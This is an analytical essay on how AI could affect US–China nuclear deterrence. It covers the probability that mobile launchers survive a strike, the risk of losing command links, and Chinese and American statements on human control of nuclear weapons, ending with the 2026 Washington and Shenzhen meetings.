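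Winter-Levy and Lalwani also argue that an American ability to disarm China would matter even if nobody fired a missile. As long as each country can retaliate, they write, the outcome of a dispute depends largely on which side cares more and will run greater risks, which could favour China in a crisis over Taiwan. If the United States could disarm China, America's superior power would count for much more, and Chinese leaders might have to give way without a war.

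### The case that a large AI lead could endanger deterrence

Pimpale agrees that a disarming strike has always been out of reach, but attributes this to cost rather than physics. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender can add missiles far more cheaply than the attacker can add interceptors. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000, the attacker would have the advantage. Economists and strategists call this comparison of missile and interceptor costs the cost-exchange ratio.

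Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military equipment about ten times cheaper to develop and build, mainly by automating the work of engineers, lawyers and managers. A country with a large lead could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites could watch mobile launchers and look for the wakes of moving submarines, while satellites with lasers could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow any submarine the satellites found, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would stop the missiles that survived.

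The projected saving is the least certain part of this argument. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales about 21 or 22 per cent. Even if AI eliminated both, 31 to 51 per cent of costs would remain, mainly for production and launches. To make equipment ten times cheaper, AI would also have to eliminate roughly 70 to 80 per cent of those remaining costs. Pimpale argues that much of this spending also goes on office work and that components would become cheaper, but the accounts alone do not support a tenfold reduction.

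Pimpale's argument also assumes that China's costs stay about the same, so it depends on the United States having a large and lasting lead in AI. If Chinese AI improved nearly as fast as American AI, China could make cheaper missiles, decoys and submarines and keep much of its present advantage.

Lalwani accepts that very rapid progress in AI could change the conclusion. Winter-Levy's case against a successful search for submarines rests partly on countermeasures, which take time to develop and deploy. The disagreement is therefore mostly about speed. China could adapt to American capabilities as they grew over decades, but its new submarines and launchers might arrive too late if that growth took only a few years. Neither view implies that the United States can disarm China now.

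### How many launchers would survive

An attack would have to be close to perfect to destroy all of China's mobile launchers. Suppose, for illustration, that China has 100 launchers and that an attack has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, ten would survive. The chance that none would survive is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

If the attacker improves its chance against each launcher to 99 per cent, one of the 100 launchers survives on average, and the chance that none survives rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. The attacker would still face retaliation about two times out of three. If China has 300 launchers, three survive on average and the chance that none survives falls to 5 per cent.

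An attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher to be 90 per cent sure of destroying all 100. For 300 launchers, it would need more than 99.96 per cent. Aiming several weapons at each launcher would help if some failed, but not if they were all aimed at the wrong place. This is why better tracking worries Chinese researchers more than additional American warheads might.

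Missile defence makes the attacker's task easier. Suppose each launcher carries one missile, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and American interceptors have a 50 per cent chance of stopping each missile that survives. The chance that no missile gets through is then about 61 per cent for 100 launchers and 22 per cent for 300, so the attacker would still take a large risk.

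### Failures that affect every launcher

These figures depend on the assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. In practice, one failure could affect them all. If China's leaders could not send an order to fire, for example, the number of surviving launchers would not matter.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that cyberattacks and strikes on command posts cut off every launcher. The chance of no retaliation from 100 launchers, each with a 99 per cent chance of destruction, is then

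0.10 + 0.90 × 0.37 ≈ 0.43

The table compares this with the earlier results, leaving out missile defence.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average number of survivors | Chance of no retaliation if command links hold | Chance of no retaliation with a 10% risk of losing all links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% | 43% |
| 300 | 99% | 3 | 5% | 14% |

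The difference is greatest when the launchers are safest. With ten expected survivors, the chance of no retaliation rises from almost zero to 10 per cent. Building more launchers could not bring it below 10 per cent, but adding a second command network could. If each network had a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the other, the chance of losing both would be 1 per cent. This supports the advice in the *Journal of Intelligence* to add backup networks.

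China may be particularly vulnerable to this kind of failure because its leaders keep tight control over nuclear weapons. They might fear ending up like Iran, which General Caine described as left "without the ability to see, coordinate, or respond effectively". Local commanders could still retaliate after losing contact with Beijing if they had permission to fire on their own, but Xi would have to trust them with nuclear weapons.

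Losing the links would not necessarily disable the deterrent permanently. A country that plans to retaliate after an attack can do so hours or days later, so surviving crews could wait until engineers restored communications. The attacker would have to keep the network down long enough to find the remaining launchers. Pimpale thinks hackers are unlikely to disable a launch-on-warning system outright, but that flaws found by AI could delay it or make leaders less confident in it.

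A single flaw can also affect all of an attacker's shots. If American software learned to recognize Chinese launchers from the wrong feature, a cheap decoy that copied this feature could mislead it everywhere at once. The United States might believe that it had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher and discover its mistake only when China retaliated with the missiles that survived.

### China's response and how it looks from Washington

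China can increase its chance of retaliating by building more missiles, hiding them better and protecting its command system. It has done the first two for decades. According to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, China at first relied on "quantitative ambiguity", keeping the number of its weapons secret so that an enemy could not be sure of destroying them all. As American detection improved, this secrecy was no longer enough, and China developed mobile and submarine-launched missiles. The United States in turn became better at detecting Chinese submarines in the South China Sea.

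AI could continue the same pattern. In the example, moving from 100 to 300 launchers reduces the chance of a fully successful attack from 37 to 5 per cent. But if better tracking raised the attacker's chance against each launcher from 99 to 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying all 300 would rise to 74 per cent. Such accuracy is far beyond what the available evidence suggests, but Chinese planners cannot easily know where American progress will stop, so they have no obvious number of missiles at which to stop building.

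American planners cannot tell how many of the additional missiles China expects to lose. If the United States does not attack, China will have all of them available to retaliate, strike first or deter American intervention over Taiwan. An earlier investigation by Buckley, from February 2024, reported that Chinese military strategists also saw nuclear weapons as a potential way to intimidate opponents, according to a summary on the Italian news site Wall Street Cina. According to the summary, China's expansion had already set off an intense debate in Washington over how to respond.

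Better concealment creates a similar problem. Decoys, tunnels and irregular movements make China's missiles harder to destroy and to count. Analysts who cannot count the missiles may assume there are more of them, and the United States may then invest in the tracking systems that worried China in the first place.

China's uses of AI are just as hard to interpret. The Rocket Force is studying how AI could help ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons get past defences, an ability that would be as useful for a first strike as for retaliation. Software that finds weaknesses in China's own command network is more clearly defensive, though the same techniques could help China attack an American network.

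Pimpale argues that these reactions could begin long before any country can carry out a disarming strike. Governments that expect to lose their deterrent have reason to enlarge their arsenals, shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning. They may also try to slow their rival by sabotaging its AI systems or disrupting its supply of equipment. Direct attacks on data centres or researchers would probably start a war. To stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead, a country would have to act early, when it would know least about whether the danger was real.

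A treaty could limit tracking satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but Pimpale doubts that the leading country would accept limits that helped only its rival. Fear of American AI could also make China less willing to limit its arsenal, which is already much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to the New York Times.

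## Human control over nuclear weapons in Chinese policy and diplomacy, 2021–2026

Since 2021, China has said several times that people must control weapons that use AI, and in November 2024 Xi applied this principle to the decision to use nuclear weapons. China took this position even though a government that fears for its nuclear deterrent has reason to avoid limits on its use of AI. None of the statements limits the use of AI to detect an attack, which is the use that researchers who fear a missed attack would most want.

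### The wording of three statements

In December 2021 China submitted its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. The paper, which is about military AI, proposed that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. It did not define "relevant" or mention nuclear weapons. The omission of nuclear weapons proves little, because the treaty deals with conventional arms.

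Parts of the paper reflect worry about a stronger rival, and most of the restraint it calls for would fall on whichever country led in AI. China asked major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" and opposed the use of superior AI to undermine another country's sovereignty or territorial security. Chinese writers had earlier accused the United States of seeking "absolute security" through prompt strike and missile defence. China also objected to man-made barriers in science and technology, apparently a complaint about American export controls.

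*Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, a commentary from India's Takshashila Institution, interprets the paper as an attempt by Beijing to present itself as a responsible power. This could be true even if Beijing's worry was sincere, since a weaker state gains both reputation and protection when others accept limits.

When Xi and President Biden met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their governments had held talks on AI that May. Saalman considers the statement an advance because China's earlier documents had not specified which weapons people must control. It is not binding, and it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

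A year later, in its white paper on arms control, China went back to the phrase "relevant weapons systems". It said that people must bear ultimate responsibility and keep these systems under control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The official English translation also introduced the term "human primacy".

| | 2021 position paper | 2024 Biden–Xi statement | 2025 white paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it | China | China and the United States | China |
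| What people must control | "Relevant" weapon systems | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "All relevant" weapons systems |
| Does the promise name nuclear weapons? | No | Yes | No |
| What it leaves open | Which systems are relevant | Everything before and after the decision | Which systems are relevant |

Saalman sees the return to the older wording as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change. But the government may only have repeated its usual diplomatic language, and this did not withdraw what Xi had affirmed with Biden. Fear of surprise attack does not explain the change well either. Satellites and programs that analyse radar data are not weapon systems, so the 2024 wording left China as free to automate its early warning as the 2025 wording did.

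### Human decisions and machine advice

A leader can keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons while software shapes the information behind it. Xi would keep the promise he made in Lima if he chose how to respond to a reported missile attack, even if software had produced the report, listed the possible responses and calculated how long he had to decide.

Requiring a person's approval for a launch also protects against false alarms but not against missed attacks. A person can refuse to fire when software reports an attack that is not happening, but has no decision to make if the software classifies a real attack as noise. A government that worried mainly about missed attacks could therefore promise human control over launches and still keep the AI it most wanted, which is software for detecting attacks.

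AI can influence a nuclear decision even if a state keeps it out of nuclear command. The American lieutenant general Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders may not know that AI helped produce the intelligence they receive. For example, an image-recognition program might mistake lorries for missile launchers, and an analyst's language model might then summarize the sighting as preparation for an attack. Neither program belongs to the nuclear command system, but the mistake could reach the leader as an established fact. Shanahan also warns of automation bias in a crisis.

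Some Chinese experts worry that leaders would trust AI too little. Saalman cites Lu Chuanying, a former head of a Chinese research centre on cyberspace governance, who fears that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would make leaders doubt those systems in an emergency. A leader might then dismiss a correct warning, which could be as serious a mistake as believing a false one.

American officials also combine human decisions with machine advice, which the Biden–Xi statement does not forbid. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" but keep it subordinate to human authority.

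### What a fuller commitment would specify

The United States, Britain and France had promised more in a 2022 UN working paper, in which they undertook to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing" a decision, the promise also covers early warning and analysis. The three governments did not mention AI, and the American position later became less clear. According to Shanahan, the US State Department put similar language into a draft declaration on military AI but removed it, along with every other reference to nuclear weapons, before publication.

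China could adopt the three countries' wording and still leave much unsettled. An officer who sees only a computer's combined assessment of the sensor data is involved in informing the decision but has little control over it. A stronger commitment would specify what the officer must be able to see, such as the separate report from each sensor, and would give people enough time and authority to reject the software's conclusion. Shanahan also wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

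The governments would also have to decide which weapons the commitment covers. Saalman notes that the United States promises "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. If the stricter rule applied only when the missile carried a nuclear warhead, another country could not easily tell which rule was in force.

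Outsiders would find it hard to check any of this. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command (NC3) systems, and a government can change its software without changing anything visible to a satellite. Saalman suggests that governments compare particular uses of AI, such as reconnaissance or testing, because general statements about control reveal so little. But disclosing more about how China uses AI to detect an attack would also help an opponent deceive Chinese sensors.

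### The military AI summits

China has been reluctant to join the largest international effort to set rules for military AI. At the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in 2023, governments agreed a Call to Action on safeguards and human oversight. Saalman counts 58 signatories. At the second, in September 2024, 63 countries endorsed a Blueprint for Action that emphasized human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Saalman writes that China endorsed neither document, but press reports in 2023 listed China among the supporters of the first, so its refusal is clearer in 2024.

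Two months after that refusal, Xi and Biden both affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. China therefore cannot have objected to the principle, although it may have objected to the Blueprint's exact wording, its other provisions or the forum.

Saalman describes the summits as Western-driven, even when South Korea was a co-host, but reports no official Chinese explanation for staying out. China's other statements suggest that it prefers UN negotiations, in which it helps to write the rules. In 2021 it called for a "universal international regime" based on broad consensus and opposed drawing ideological lines. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2024, it argued that banning unacceptable weapons would require a legal instrument, while measures to reduce risk would be enough for the rest. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country is constructively engaged in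 governing military AI and advocates a "people-centered approach". Preferring UN negotiations has little downside for China in the meantime, since a universal treaty could take many years.

India also refused to endorse either document. Like China, it has a no-first-use policy and a much smaller nuclear force than the United States. The two countries may have refused because they felt insecure about their deterrents or because they disliked rules that others had drafted, but their refusals alone do not show which reason applied.

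### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

In September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington, the American scholar Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and the Chinese scholar Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University published proposals for dealing with AI in a crisis. Jiang had warned in 2019 that autonomous weapons could cause an accidental launch. Both scholars took part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

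Sisson argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or come under an outsider's control. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* explains that the country under attack would have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the intrusion. Chinese analysts had expressed the same fear about cyberattacks.

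Jiang proposed that the two countries ban AI from autonomously deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without that definition, one government could use the phrase to mean that a person must approve each action, and the other to mean only that a person switched the system on.

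His third proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. For example, one country's defensive software might detect an intruder and automatically disable a computer abroad, and the other country's software might treat this as an attack and retaliate. A hotline would let one government tell the other that its software had acted by accident, or that officials were still investigating.

China's political system may prevent a hotline from working quickly enough. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States, Chinese officials did not answer American calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that Chinese officials avoid talking to their American counterparts until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. A junior officer who knew that an intrusion was accidental might not dare to say so. Xi's tight control makes an automated launch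 unlikely, but it also slows the communication that could correct a machine's mistake.

The proposals would restrict autonomous attacks more than deliberate ones. Under Sisson's rule, an American commander could still order an AI-enabled attack on China's nuclear command system. Jiang's rule would forbid an autonomous attack but not one ordered by a person. Both rules could prevent an unintended war, but neither would do much to reassure a Chinese planner who feared a deliberate disarming strike. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

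### The Washington and Shenzhen meetings

Some of the agreements the two governments reached in Washington later that month resemble Jiang's hotline. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they established an AI Dialogue, which will next meet in November, and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments announced the steps. They did not say whether the AI channel would cover military incidents or whether the military memorandum would cover AI, so neither is yet the dedicated military AI hotline that Jiang wanted.

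Xi seemed keener on safeguards than President Trump. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new ones because he wanted to keep America's lead in AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing the dialogue as a way to share methods for testing advanced models and to keep "human judgment firmly in command".

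The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, first with each other and then with President Putin of Russia. Their only joint text covered nuclear weapons and other matters but did not mention AI. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Chinese state media and the Kremlin published the declaration, but the White House had not released any document when Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* appeared.

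There are only separate accounts of the meeting between Xi and Trump. China's version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view and does not mention military or nuclear uses. Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

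Bessent gave a stronger version on American television the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Bessent's account is therefore stronger evidence of what an American official understood than of what Xi promised.

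Bessent's version is also broader but less exact than the Biden–Xi statement. A nuclear launch is a major military action, but a cyberattack on a warning radar may not be. Being "involved" is weaker than being in control, because someone who approves an operation but lets software choose its targets has still been involved in it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

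### Does insecurity make China resist rules?

A state unsure whether it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has good reasons to resist limits and transparency. Limiting AI in early warning could cause the state to miss more attacks. Disclosing how it hides its missiles or combines its sensor data would help an attacker. The state would also find it hard to tell whether a stronger rival was obeying the same limits, and would lose more if the rival cheated.

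China's behaviour partly fits this argument. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Beijing has consistently rejected talks on a three-way treaty to reduce nuclear arms because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. China also discloses much less about its nuclear command system than the United States does. In 2018 two scholars at Tsinghua University, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, suggested that states threatened by AI-assisted reconnaissance could attack the enemy's detection devices or use strategic deception, which works only if the enemy does not know about it.

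But Chinese scholars have also considered remedies other than secrecy. Chen and Zhu thought AI could help verify disarmament, and Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that it could make arms control agreements more effective.

The US record is a more serious objection to the argument that China is cautious about rules because it doubts its ability to retaliate. The United States has a far more secure second strike than China, yet it removed nuclear weapons from its declaration on military AI, and Trump was more reluctant than Xi to accept safeguards. A country may resist rules to protect a lead in technology, and China may resist them to catch up. Doubt about retaliation is one possible cause of China's caution, but resistance to rules is weak evidence of it. The argument better explains why the United States can risk publishing more about its nuclear command system.

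China would arguably gain more than the United States from rules protecting nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Its missiles depend on orders from a few leaders in Beijing, so if its command links failed, China could lose the use of many missiles, however many launchers it built. A rule against attacking those links could reduce that risk. Jiang's proposed ban on autonomous attacks shows that at least one Chinese specialist sees value in protecting these systems.

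The rule would protect China against a deliberate attack only if it covered attacks ordered by people as well as autonomous ones. China would also have to give up similar attacks on American systems, although the PLA has long regarded American dependence on networks as a weakness to exploit. The United States might object that some Chinese command posts and sensors also serve conventional forces, so sparing them would help China in a war over Taiwan.

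China would have to say which systems the rule protected, and a list of command posts and cables would help an attacker who broke the rule. The two countries could begin with publicly known equipment, such as early-warning satellites and large radars. That would protect the sensors China needs to detect an attack, but not the hidden links through which Xi would order retaliation.
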